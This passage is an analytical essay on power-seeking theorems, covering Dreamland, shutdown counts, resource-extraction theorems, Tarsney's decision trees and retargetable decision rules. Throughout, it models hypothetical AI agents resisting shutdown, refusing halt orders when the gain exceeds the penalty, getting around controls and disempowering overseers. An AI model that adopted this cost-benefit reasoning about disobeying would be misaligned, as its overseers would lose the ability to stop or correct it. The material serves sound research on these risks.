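Shutdown does badly in the count partly because *off* is a single state. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replaces it with a network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room of the eight-state environment. Three states are enough if the agent can also stay in each of them. One matches the right-hand entrance, and the other two match R1 and R2. By Proposition 6.9, entering Dreamland is then optimal for most reward functions, compared with entering either room. This holds at every discount rate, whereas the case against shutdown relied on average reward.

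Suppose there are nine states outside Dreamland in which the agent could settle and m states inside it, and each of them is equally likely to be the best. Entering Dreamland is then optimal in m/(m + 9) of cases:

| States in Dreamland | Entering is optimal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 91 | 91% |

Dreamland also has very high POWER. An agent inside it can move to the best of the m states and stay there, which gives a POWER of m/(m + 1) if rewards are independent and uniform. For 91 states that is about 0.99, compared with ½ for *off* and ⅔ for the right-hand room. An agent that can only choose among Dreamland's states therefore has nearly the highest POWER possible, because POWER measures control over which of the model's states the agent occupies, regardless of whether those states involve influence over anything else.

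Thorstad presents the theorem's defenders with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove, because designers could teach their agents about Dreamland and most would go there instead of resisting. The defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states in Dreamland are and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he thinks giving it means abandoning the style of argument that led to shutdown avoidance. If an agent treats 91 states much as it would treat one, the number of states is little help in predicting what it will do.

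Accepting the conclusion is a weak option for anyone who has to enforce a halt instruction. Dreamland counts as a halt only if its states consume few resources, and an agent that stays there by running on rented computers is still using resources. This option also works only if agents' goals distinguish among Dreamland's states, as the count assumes.

The better reply is to count states that the agent values alike as one. Dreamland then becomes a single state, the share of cases that favour entering it falls to 10 per cent, and the shutdown result still holds in the smaller model. This rule is sensible because relabelling one halted state as 91 copies that differ in nothing the agent cares about shouldn't change a prediction about the agent's behaviour.

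But the rule also applies outside Dreamland. Suppose the nine outside states differ only in which data centre runs the simulations. If the goal concerns only the results, they count as one state, so halting is optimal in half of the cases instead of a tenth. Whether two states count as the same therefore depends on the goal, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to apply without knowledge of the goal. Thorstad writes that once we discuss how agents evaluate states, we "lose access to most of Turner and colleagues' results".

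A modeller who is unsure which case applies can weight each by its probability. If the modeller is 90 per cent confident that the agent values all 91 states in Dreamland alike, and 10 per cent confident that it values them independently, the probability that entering is optimal is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 91%, or about 18 per cent. Changing only this assumption about the agent's goals, so that the two cases have equal weight, raises the probability to about 51 per cent.

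Adding states to the halt can also make halting optimal less often. The world usually carries on after an agent stops, and we might model this as a long loop of states that the agent can't influence. If the rewards in the loop are independent and uniform, their average is close to ½. Halting is then best only if all nine outside states are worth less than about ½, which has a probability of 1/512, or 0.2 per cent. So halting is optimal in 10 per cent of cases if it is a single state, 91 per cent if it offers 91 states to choose from, and 0.2 per cent if it is a long loop that the agent can't steer.

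The modeller also chooses how often a halted agent earns its reward. The agent earns it at every step in Turner and colleagues' model, but only once in Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023).

### Rewards for whole histories

All of these models attach rewards to states, but a goal may also concern how events unfold, such as a requirement that the agent ask for approval before each purchase. A model can represent such a goal by including a record of past actions in the state, so that the same situation reached through different actions counts as different states.

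Consider an agent that acts five times and has two actions to choose from each time. At the first step, one of them is to halt. Suppose that every complete history is equally likely to be the best for the agent's goal. The answer now depends on the record:

- *The record continues.* The halted agent's program goes on choosing actions, which no longer have any effect, and the record still includes them. Sixteen histories begin with halting and sixteen begin with carrying on. Halting is optimal in 50 per cent of cases.
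- *The record ends with the halt.* There is one history in which the agent halts and there are sixteen in which it carries on, so halting is optimal in 1 case out of 17, or about 6 per cent.

The first figure stays at 50 per cent as steps are added, while the second roughly halves with each one. The agent has the same influence on the world in both versions, which differ only in whether its goal can depend on choices that have no effect.

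In another version, halting remains one of the two actions at every step, and the record ends when the agent halts. The agent can halt at any of the five steps or not at all, which makes six histories, and halting at once is best in one of them.

Turner grants that the tendency to avoid shutdown vanishes for unrestricted goals of this kind. If a reward can depend on the agent's entire record of actions, it is easy to write one that makes any chosen sequence of actions optimal. But he regards a record that continues after the agent's destruction as artificial. A security camera in the room would not capture the choices of an agent that no longer exists, so the usual argument for survival would still apply to a goal based on its footage. He also expects the goals people give AI systems to be highly structured, so he thinks the tendency should reappear in practice.

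The point about the camera holds for an agent that has been destroyed. It is less convincing for a halted agent whose program is still running while its outputs go nowhere, since an ordinary log file can record those outputs. Goals surely have some structure, but they need not attach value only to states. People often care how a result came about, and an instruction such as "finish the simulations without exceeding the budget" covers how the work is done as well as the result. The theorem can't by itself support the expectation that the tendency will reappear, because that is a claim about which goals are likely.

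In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) also objects that adding up rewards over time assumes something fairly specific about an agent's final goals. He uses finite decision trees instead. A tree consists of the agent's choices, chance events, and final outcomes. A strategy gives each outcome a probability, and the agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility. Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goal by drawing the utility function at random, so that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any permutation of it.

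In this setting, a pause leaves the agent no worse off if it can still bring about the same outcomes with the same probabilities afterwards. A cap removes some strategies and adds none, so refusing is at least as good as obeying for every utility function. Redirection to another task is harder to judge because obeying makes some outcomes possible but rules out others. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but he proves that no measure of power of the relevant kind can rank all the options an agent might face. When neither option ranks above the other, predicting the agent's choice requires information about its goal. He thinks predictions based on the usefulness of power are more reliable for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

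Tarsney's approach removes the assumption about rewards for states, but the modeller must still decide what counts as one outcome. If the outcomes in the five-step example are complete histories, halting can be optimal in either 50 or 6 per cent of cases, as before. If the only outcomes are "halted" and "carried on", halting is optimal in 50 per cent of cases.

### Other assumptions about the environment

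The model of Turner and colleagues has finitely many states, so a modeller has to divide a continuous budget into levels. The number of levels affects the count in the same way as the number of states in Dreamland. The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, but a real agent may not know whether the overseer intends to restart it. A modeller can treat the agent's beliefs as states, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

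Theorem 6.13 also requires exact symmetry. Suppose a running computer has a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step and takes one step to repair. In the long run it works about 99 per cent of the time and is under repair for the rest, whereas a halted agent spends all its time in *off*. No relabelling turns one pattern into the other, so the theorem doesn't apply to the comparison, even though the difference seems trivial. Turner and colleagues leave sets that are "almost similar" to future work.

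If every step of running carries some chance of a breakdown that puts the agent in *off* for good, the agent is certain to end up there whatever it does. All policies then earn the same average reward, so obeying a shutdown order ties with refusing it for every reward function. This is true even if a breakdown is expected only once in a million years, because no finite stretch of time affects average reward. A discounted model avoids this problem, but the shutdown theorem doesn't apply to it. The modeller can also avoid it by giving breakdowns in different places their own terminal states, as in the Pac-Man example.

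Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend beyond finite environments and optimal policies. They may well be right for small irregularities such as the repairable computer. But this has to be checked for each model, because the case of irreparable failure shows that a tiny change in the environment can remove the tendency altogether.

### Signs that the result comes from the model

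Before relying on a prediction about a halt instruction, one can change the model in ways that shouldn't matter and count again. The following signs suggest that the prediction reflects how someone drew the halt:

- The halted state is terminal, although the instruction allows the agent to resume or to keep working.
- The prediction changes when we merge states that the agent's goal doesn't distinguish, or split one state into several such states.
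- The model applies a fine division to what happens if the agent refuses and a coarse one to what happens if it obeys.
- The same argument would show that the agent wants to enter Dreamland.
- The gain from refusing is so small that a modest cost of refusing would cancel it.
- The count treats ties as cases of refusing, even though the agent could reach its best outcome while obeying.
- The agent could still refuse tomorrow, but the model treats obeying today as final.
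- The answer depends on whether the record of the agent's actions continues after the halt.
- The argument uses average reward, but no running agent could last forever.

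## Checking whether the result covers resources

An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown but no reason to buy anything. In the simulation project, refusing a permanent shutdown was the only optimal course for 68 per cent of goals, while breaching a cap on computing time was the only optimal course for 38 per cent. For the 30 per cent of goals that make up the difference, it is best to stay in *small* forever. An agent with one of these goals would resist shutdown but would lose nothing by obeying an order to stop buying computing time.

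### The resource conjecture

The 2021 theorems concern which states an agent can reach. Resources don't appear in them, so a state where the agent holds a million computers counts the same as one where it holds none. After presenting the shutdown result, Turner and colleagues conjecture that for patient agents, those with γ near 1, the best policy usually involves amassing resources as a form of power, at the expense of everyone else in the environment, but they describe this as an extrapolation.

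A proof that covers resources would have to apply to agents that discount future reward slightly, whereas the shutdown theorem uses average reward. It would also have to show how keeping options open relates to holding resources, and that other agents lose when this one gains. On the last point, Turner and colleagues write that they "do not yet formally understand" if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

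If acquiring extra resources has no downside, they can't hurt an agent, since it can leave them unused. This is a natural argument for connecting options with resources, and the same reasoning showed that breaching a resource cap is never worse than obeying it. The reasoning fails if acquiring the resources has any downside, even a delay of one step.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

In the counterexample from Turner and colleagues' appendix, the action that leads to more POWER is optimal for only a third of goals. The following environment reproduces the counterexample's numbers and shows how this can happen. The agent begins at *start* and can go to a depot or to a junction. At the depot it can stay forever or continue to the junction. From the junction it must go to A or B, where it stays forever. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

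An agent at the depot can still settle in three places: the depot, A or B. At γ = 1 its POWER is ¾, the average of the largest of three draws. An agent at the junction can settle only in A or B, so its POWER is ⅔. But the depot is the best of the three places for only a third of goals. For the other two thirds, A or B is best, and visiting the depot first delays the agent's arrival there by one step. If γ is close enough to 1, this delay lowers its total reward by roughly the destination's reward minus the depot's. Going straight to the junction is therefore optimal with probability ⅔.

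Turner and colleagues explain that POWER depends on the mean of optimal value across goals, whereas the probability that an action is optimal behaves like a median. For the third of goals that favour the depot, access to it adds ¼ to the reward per step on average. For the others, the detour reduces reward only once, by less than one unit. The mean gain per step across all goals is therefore a third of ¼, or 1/12, which is the difference between ¾ and ⅔, but the median change is a slight loss.

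Because the loss is so small, the example is weak evidence that real agents would pass up resources. But it shows that an action can give the agent more POWER without being optimal for most goals, so the conjecture needs a condition that excludes such cases. Turner and colleagues' fork in the road, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, is one such condition. However, acquiring resources often looks more like visiting the depot than like choosing at a fork, because the agent can usually still do what it would have done without them.

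### A theorem about resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built resources into their model. It divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent allocates resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it has allocated to a region determine what it can do there, and the action may use them up, return them or produce more. Unallocated resources carry over to the next step. Resources can be energy, matter, a technology or the means of reaching another region.

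The agent's utility is a sum over the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. Nothing that happens along the way counts, and resources have no value except for what the agent can do with them. The agent chooses a strategy that gives the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility for it.

A "cheap lunch" is a sequence of actions in one region that returns at least the resources the agent puts in at each step, and at some step yields something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind projects such as solar panels, which repay the energy it takes to make them. The formal definition is stricter than this example, since it doesn't allow even a temporary loss. They prove three theorems:

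- *Theorem 1.* Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and an optimal strategy leaves it enough spare resources for a cheap lunch there. Then at least one optimal strategy extracts new resources from the region.
- *Theorem 2.* Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and the proceeds of a cheap lunch there would let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy extracts new resources from the region.
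- *Theorem 3.* Suppose the agent does care about the region, but its best and worst states differ in utility by at most Δ. If the gain elsewhere is larger than Δ, every optimal strategy still extracts new resources from it.

The proofs compare what the agent gains elsewhere with what it loses in the region. If it extracts nothing from the region, it can achieve at most some value u elsewhere. With the extra resources, it can achieve more than u. An agent that is indifferent to the region loses nothing there by taking them, so it does better overall. An agent that cares about the region can lose up to Δ there, so it must gain more than Δ elsewhere to be sure of doing better overall.

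None of this requires permuting rewards or counting goals. Theorem 2 covers every agent of this kind that is indifferent to the region and can use its resources. But it shows only that the agent extracts something at least once, and the agent could still leave most of the region alone. Tarsney also points out that the model makes specific assumptions about the environment, such as separate regions and fixed rules for producing resources, so it offers limited support for a claim about a wide range of situations.

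### The Bit Universe

The paper's toy example, the Bit Universe, leads to more extreme behaviour. Each region contains the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit per region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each region weighted by how much the agent cares about it.

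Suppose the agent gives no weight to region h and positive weight to all the others. If the other regions start with at least as many 0s as h has bits, every optimal strategy burns all of h's bits or all but one. If two remained and there was still a 0 elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If there were no 0s elsewhere, the agent must have burned bits there that it could have kept by burning h's bits instead.

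A halt instruction in this universe might limit how many of h's bits the agent may burn. In one example, the universe has only one region besides h. Both regions have three bits, and the other region starts as 000.

| Bits the agent may burn in h | Most 1s it can achieve in the other region |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |

An agent that must stop after one bit ends up with two 1s instead of three, so it has a reason to refuse. But if refusing would get it only one more bit, it would gain nothing. If the other region had started as 110, one unit of energy would have completed it, and the agent would lose nothing by obeying a later order to stop. How much energy the agent wants therefore depends on how much it can still use.

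If the agent gives h a positive weight, it leaves at most one 0 there and changes or burns the rest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent doesn't leave h alone, whatever its values are. In the Bit Universe this follows partly from the form of the utility function, because the agent can value h only for its 1s. The general model also allows an agent that highly values h staying exactly as it is. For that agent Δ is large, and Theorem 3 may not imply that it interferes with h.

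### When the agent leaves a region alone

The agent has no reason to extract resources from a region if extraction would use up more than it yields, or if the agent can't use the resources elsewhere. It also leaves the region alone if it values the region's present state more than what it could gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that extraction is unlikely to use up more than it yields in the region where people live. Each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the biomass on an average square metre holds about 10⁸ joules. They add that richer supplies in space would not protect the Earth, since the agent could take both.

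The last point relies on the model's assumption that the agent acts in every region at every step, so work in the asteroid belt never takes time away from work on Earth. An agent with limited time or attention has to choose, and might leave a poorer source alone while it was busy with a richer one.

Trade is another way to obtain resources. In the model, the agent trades with people as long as trade yields more than force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it is reasonable to expect this only of a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. A machine that no one could stop from rearranging the region would do so, unless its utility function gave it a reason not to.

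### The price of refusing

Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, puts 3 units of resources into it and gets 5 back. Each unit it gains adds 1 to its utility elsewhere, so the net gain is 2. Its overseer now orders it to stop. Refusing may have a price: the provider may close the agent's account, the overseer may impose a penalty, or the agent may need resources to get around the controls. If this price is c, refusing is worth

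5 − 3 − c = 2 − c.

The agent gains by refusing only if c is less than 2. At c = 1 it gains 1, and at c = 3 it loses 1. If c is uncertain, its expected value matters. A 10 per cent chance of a penalty of 15 has an expected value of 1.5, which isn't enough to deter the agent, but the same chance of a penalty of 25 has an expected value of 2.5, which is enough.

The threshold depends on when the order arrives and what it leaves open:

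| Situation | Price at which refusing stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| The order arrives before the agent has invested anything | 2 |
| The agent has already spent the 3 but hasn't collected the 5 | 5 |
| The order still permits trade with a net gain of 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The order covers ten such regions, and the agent pays the price only once | 20 |

An overseer can therefore make obedience more attractive without increasing the penalty for refusing. The agent has less to lose by obeying if the order comes early or if the agent may still obtain some of the resources by acceptable means. A one-off penalty becomes less effective as the number of opportunities grows.

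The theorems don't determine c or show whether an actual overseer can make refusing cost more than 2. Theorem 2 assumes that a cheap lunch exists. If the cost of taking from the region rises from 3 to 6 because of the overseer's response, there is no cheap lunch and the theorem doesn't apply. In the model of Turner and colleagues, we could represent a penalty as a low reward in the state that follows refusal. But the permutations that define "most" reward functions move that low reward to other states, including those that follow obedience, so the count doesn't hold the penalty fixed.

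### Shutdown avoidance and resource seeking are separate claims

Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' argument shifts its premise. Arguments for catastrophe need a claim about disempowering humanity, but the theorems support a claim about avoiding shutdown. That claim matters mainly later in the argument, when someone replies that people could simply switch off a dangerous agent.

Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. First, a defender could say that an agent needs resources to keep its options open and must stop people from using theirs to remove those options. Thorstad replies that an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. Second, a defender could appeal to the definition of POWER. But more POWER means only that the agent is better placed to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or to save the whales.

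In these models, avoiding shutdown and seeking resources don't always go together. Some agents in the simulation project avoid shutdown without seeking resources. In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent can seek resources without avoiding shutdown. Every strategy there ends with HALT, and only the final state counts, so an agent that has stripped a region of its resources and used them has no reason to keep running. It would resist an order to stop acquiring resources halfway through, but not an order to shut down once it had finished.

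Part of Thorstad's objection applies only to the catastrophic version of the claim, which isn't needed to show that an AI would resist an order to stop buying computing time. Showing that does require a result about resources, which the shutdown theorem doesn't provide.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares do have a result about resources, but in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad finds it unsurprising. He says we should expect an agent indifferent to humanity to treat people badly, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning with little care for their welfare. He adds that designers could give the region where people live a high weight, and the agent would then move resources there from elsewhere.

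This would protect the people, but it wouldn't make the agent obedient. An agent that gave their region a high weight would still have a reason to extract resources from every other region on their behalf. If its overseer told it to stop, it would compare the benefit it could still bring them with the disadvantages of refusing, so even a benevolent agent could have a reason to refuse.

### Which tendencies survive

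The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also studied what follows if we assume very little about an agent's designers. According to Thorstad, Gallow's results show only that agents tend to preserve their options and current goals, and to leave less of the future to chance. Tarsney reports that Gallow accepts some convergent instrumental goals but doesn't count power-seeking among them.

Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people could remove some of an agent's options, because it leaves the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent that takes computing time by force may lose the chance to trade with its provider or to receive a larger budget next year. Gallow also distinguishes a tendency to keep options open from a tendency to maximise the chance that they stay open. An agent could avoid closing off an option today without using resources to raise the option's chance of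 staying open from 95 to 99 per cent.

Tarsney is more favourable to the idea that agents seek power. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of probability distributions over outcomes, and considers four ways in which one position can offer a wider range than another. For each, he asks how likely an agent with a randomly generated utility function is to choose the more powerful position. The random utilities must treat all outcomes alike, rule nothing out, and give the agent at least some preference.

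| How the more powerful position compares | The random agent's choice |
|---|---|
| It offers everything the weaker one does, and more | More likely to choose it than the weaker one |
| It extends the weaker one's range in every direction | Certain to choose it |
| It offers more once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely to choose it as the weaker one |
| It extends the range in every direction once we relabel the outcomes | More likely to choose it than the weaker one |

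Resources such as money, energy and computing time fit the second row best. Suppose a research agent with three possible results can use its present computing time to make any one of them 50 per cent likely and the others 25 per cent each. With more computing time, it can make its favourite 60 per cent likely and the others 20 per cent each. Any agent that prefers some of the results to others does better with the extra time.

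Adding a risk to refusal changes this. Suppose an agent that refuses an order to stop buying computing time has a probability p of ending up with its worst result, which has a utility of 0. An agent that assigns 1 to its favourite result and 0 to the other two refuses if 0.6(1 − p) > 0.5, so it accepts a risk of up to about 17 per cent. An agent that is equally happy with two of the results can raise its chance of getting one of them from 75 to 80 per cent, so it accepts a risk of up to about 6 per cent. Without the added risk, both are certain to refuse, but at a risk of 10 per cent only the first does. Tarsney shows more generally that every agent in the second row will accept a small enough risk for the sake of more power.

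Tarsney warns that treating resources this way involves "quite a bit of idealization", since it assumes that they help with every end. If an obedient agent can already guarantee some result, such as leaving its budget unspent, more computing time can't improve on that guarantee. The range then doesn't grow in every direction, and an agent that wants to leave its budget unspent has no reason to buy more computing time.

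Most real choices involve a trade-off, which makes the comparison harder. Suppose there are three possible results. If an agent obeys the order, it keeps the help of a safety team that can rule out any one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. If it refuses, it loses the team but gains enough computing time to give one result a probability of 60 per cent and the others 20 per cent each.

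| Agent's goal | Expected utility if it obeys | Expected utility if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Only one result is good | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Only one result is bad | 1 | 0.8 |

An agent that is hard to please refuses, and one that is easy to please obeys. These figures come from the case Tarsney uses to prove that no measure of power can rank all options. The assumptions about the random utilities allow most of them to resemble either row.

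The trade-off matters less if an agent can acquire nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with almost any goal, so the agent may give up a lot to get it. In a world with many powerful actors, Tarsney expects the pursuit of power to carry great risks and close off some desirable options, so we can predict less about an agent's behavior from the fact that power is useful. An agent deciding whether to rent more computing time is normally in the second situation.

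A person can also have power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza, where everyone would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested. Each member can bring about any order, so they all have absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't defer to each other, one person's power does limit another's. A halt instruction that the agent would rather not follow creates such a conflict, because the agent can get its way only if the overseer can't enforce the order. Disempowering the overseer is therefore useful in that dispute, but it doesn't follow that disempowering people is useful in general.

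### What a defender can still claim

A defender of the resource argument can drop the conjecture and make a conditional claim. If an agent maximises expected utility, and having more resources would raise that utility by more than refusing would lower it, then the agent will refuse an order to stop acquiring them. This claim doesn't require that most goals favour refusing or that the agent prefers to avoid shutdown. It also applies to an agent with benevolent goals.

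The claim is most worrying when the overseer is unlikely to notice a refusal, or when the agent is much stronger than anyone who could penalise it. It is less worrying when the agent has nearly finished its task or can get most of what it needs by permitted means. An agent that rents its computers from a provider who would cut it off for disobeying has a strong reason to obey, unless it can first get computers elsewhere.

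A defender can also point out that the odds need not be high to justify concern. Tarsney notes that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough. He thinks the most useful figure would be the probability that such an agent seeks power when its chance of success is limited and it would lose a lot by failing. Calculating this requires a well-founded probability distribution over the agent's goals and an estimate of how much it would stand to lose, and his theorems provide neither.

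## Checking the agent's decision rule

The counts so far are for an agent that always picks the best option for its goal. No trained AI system does this reliably. An agent that rents computing time for a laboratory may misjudge what the time is worth, settle for an adequate plan or act partly at random. If the argument that an agent would refuse to stop depended on perfect choice, it would not apply to this one.

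*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) argues that a decision procedure only has to be retargetable, not perfect, to tend to seek power. A procedure is retargetable if permuting its parameters can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

### One halt problem under several rules

Take the earlier choice between halting and refusing for outcome A or B, this time with utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Halting has each utility in two of the six permutations. The agent might choose by any of the following rules:

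- A maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility, and a minimiser picks the one with the lowest.
- A softmax chooser picks an outcome of utility u with a probability proportional to e^(u/T). T is the temperature. At a low temperature the agent behaves almost like a maximiser, and at a high one it chooses almost at random.
- A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes whose utility reaches a threshold.
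- An obedient rule halts whatever the utilities are.

| Decision rule | Chance of halting if it is worth 2 | If it is worth 1 | If it is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimiser | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Satisficer, threshold 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Random outcome | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always obeys | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The maximiser refuses in four of the six permutations, as before. The minimiser also refuses in four, although it ranks the outcomes in the opposite order. The softmax chooser is more likely to refuse than to halt in the same four permutations as the maximiser. At temperatures above about 2.1, it would be more likely to refuse in all six, because its choice is then nearly random and two of the three outcomes involve refusing.

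The satisficer never favours halting. It strictly favours refusing in the two permutations where halting is worth 0, and the other four are ties. In a tie, the agent still refuses half the time. Turner and Tadepalli's own satisficer example, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3, splits the same way, although they claim in the caption that every rule they compare has a strict preference in two thirds of the permutations.

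Every rule in the table except the obedient one halts with probability one third, averaged over the six permutations. These rules depend only on the outcomes' utilities, not on their labels, so each outcome must be chosen equally often across all the assignments. A better optimiser's probability of halting varies more sharply with the utility of halting, but its average is the same.

The decision rules give different results when refusing carries a fixed penalty. If the penalty lowers the utility of A and B by 0.5, the maximiser's choices don't change. The satisficer now always halts when halting has a utility of 2, because neither alternative reaches its threshold. This raises its average chance of halting to one half. The softmax chooser's average rises to about 0.42. A small penalty can therefore affect an imperfect agent more than a perfect one.

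### The definition and the counting proof

In the simplest case, a single permutation turns every parameter setting that makes the agent favour halting into one that makes it favour refusing. Turner and Tadepalli call this simple retargetability. It implies that, in each orbit (the set of permuted versions of one parameter setting), at least as many settings make the agent favour refusing as make it favour halting.

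For a stronger result they need several permutations. A rule is retargetable n times from halting to refusing if, in each orbit, we can choose n permutations that meet three conditions whenever we apply them to a parameter that favours halting:

1. Each permutation produces a parameter that favours refusing.
2. The new parameter is one that the decision procedure allows.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different ones.

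Theorem 3.6 then states that in every orbit, at least n times as many members favour refusing as favour halting. To prove this, let H be the set of members of an orbit that favour halting. Applying the first permutation to H gives a set of the same size, since a permutation never sends two parameters to the same place. By the first two conditions, every parameter in this new set is allowed and favours refusing. Each of the other permutations gives another such set, and by the third condition none of these sets overlap. So at least n times as many members favour refusing as favour halting.

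For the maximiser, H contains two assignments, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which list the utilities of halt, A and B in that order. Swapping the utilities of halt and A gives (1, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 1). Swapping the utilities of halt and B gives (0, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 2). These four results are all different, so n is 2 and the count is four to two.

An example adapted from the paper's appendix shows why the third condition is necessary. In it, a strange rule halts for (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) and refuses for the other three assignments. Both swaps turn every halting case into a refusing one, but this doesn't make refusing cases twice as common as halting ones, because each refusing case arises from two different halting cases.

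The second condition matters when only some goals are possible. If the designers can guarantee that halting always has the highest utility, neither swap yields an allowed parameter and the theorem doesn't apply. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* applies the condition to training-compatible goals, those for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. It permutes rewards only within that set and concludes, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent avoids shutdown in a new situation for n/(n+1) of these goals. This doesn't show whether training is equally likely to produce each of them.

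The theorem also settles a conjecture from the 2021 paper. If refusing leads to 500 separate copies of what halting leads to, refusing is optimal for at least 500 times as many members of each orbit as halting is.

The theorem gives no useful bound for the satisficer, whose H is empty. The three conditions then hold trivially, and the theorem guarantees only that at least zero members favour refusing. We know that two do because we worked them out directly.

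### Rules with a bias towards halting

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided that refusing to halt gives the agent n copies of the options it would have by halting. This covers maximisers, softmax choosers, satisficers and agents that pick the best of a few randomly drawn plans. The theorem doesn't require a finite environment, but they don't yet see how to apply it to partially observed environments with infinitely many states.

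The obedient rule falls outside this result because its choice depends on which outcome is the halt. It halts under all six permutations of the utilities, so the first condition fails. Turner and Tadepalli call this kind of rule "stubborn" and use it as their example of a procedure that is not retargetable.

Many rules lie between the two. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option by default, and picks at random from the best fraction q of it. Turner and Tadepalli prove the tendency for quantilisers whose base distribution is uniform. They conjecture that it also holds if each outcome on the larger side is at least as probable as each outcome on the smaller side. But an agent that imitates cooperative employees would have a base distribution in which halting is far more common than refusing.

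If the base distribution gives halting a probability of 0.9 and A and B 0.05 each, the result depends on how selective the agent is:

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of halting if it is worth 2 | If it is worth 1 | If it is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Best 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With mild selection, the agent usually halts even when halting is the worst outcome for its goal, but with strong selection it chooses exactly as the maximiser does. A bias towards obedience therefore protects the overseer only while the agent doesn't search too hard for something better. The obedient rule doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't compare utilities.

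### Trained policies in Montezuma's Revenge

Under all of these rules, the agent chooses among outcomes, and the examples assume that it can bring about whichever one it chooses. Choosing an outcome at random is different from choosing each action at random. If refusing takes five correct steps in a row, with four possible actions at each, an agent that picks its actions at random succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random and can achieve it refuses two times out of three.

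Turner and Tadepalli account for the agent's skill by treating the whole training process as the decision procedure. This procedure takes a reward function as its parameter and produces a policy. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. The game was long difficult for learning algorithms because rewards are rare.

They prove results for three simplified cases:

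- *The first move.* The player has five actions. A learner tries actions for 100 trials, mostly repeating the best one so far but exploring with probability ε, and then settles on the action with the highest estimated reward. It finds the best action with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent if ε is 0.2. For any one action, at least four times as many permuted rewards lead it to choose one of the other four.
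- *The final screen.* An agent maximises the reward of the screen it sees at step 1,000, and each screen can have any reward. Far more screens require leaving the first room than staying in it. If there are a thousand times as many, at least a thousand times as many permuted reward functions make the agent leave.
- *The final inventory.* The reward is now a weighted count of four kinds of item: keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains only a key. For positive weights, at least three times as many permutations make a reward maximiser leave as make it stay.

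Only the first of these agents learns anything, and it learns just one move. The other two find the best result by assumption.

The paper's argument about realistic learning algorithms is informal. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, scores zero in this game and never picks up the first key. No choice of item weights would make it leave the room, so it isn't retargetable in this respect. A learner that can explore a few more rooms is retargetable. If it stays for the key, the key must have a higher weight than the sword outside, so swapping the two weights sends it out for the sword. Go-Explore, the algorithm that eventually solved the game, is "probably" even more retargetable.

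Turner and Tadepalli conjecture from these cases that training algorithms become more retargetable as they improve. If a reward function gives 1 for the starting position and 0 for everything else, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If that reward is moved to the end of the game, only an algorithm good enough to finish the game learns to pursue it. Likewise, they wrote in 2022 that existing agents were harmless because they couldn't learn the complex actions needed to stay active against their designers' wishes, but that more capable agents might learn them.

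This is a plausible account of what better training makes possible. Concluding that agents would seek power in the real world requires two further assumptions, which the paper labels as speculation: that highly trained agents pursue internal goals, and that different rewards in training would produce different goals.

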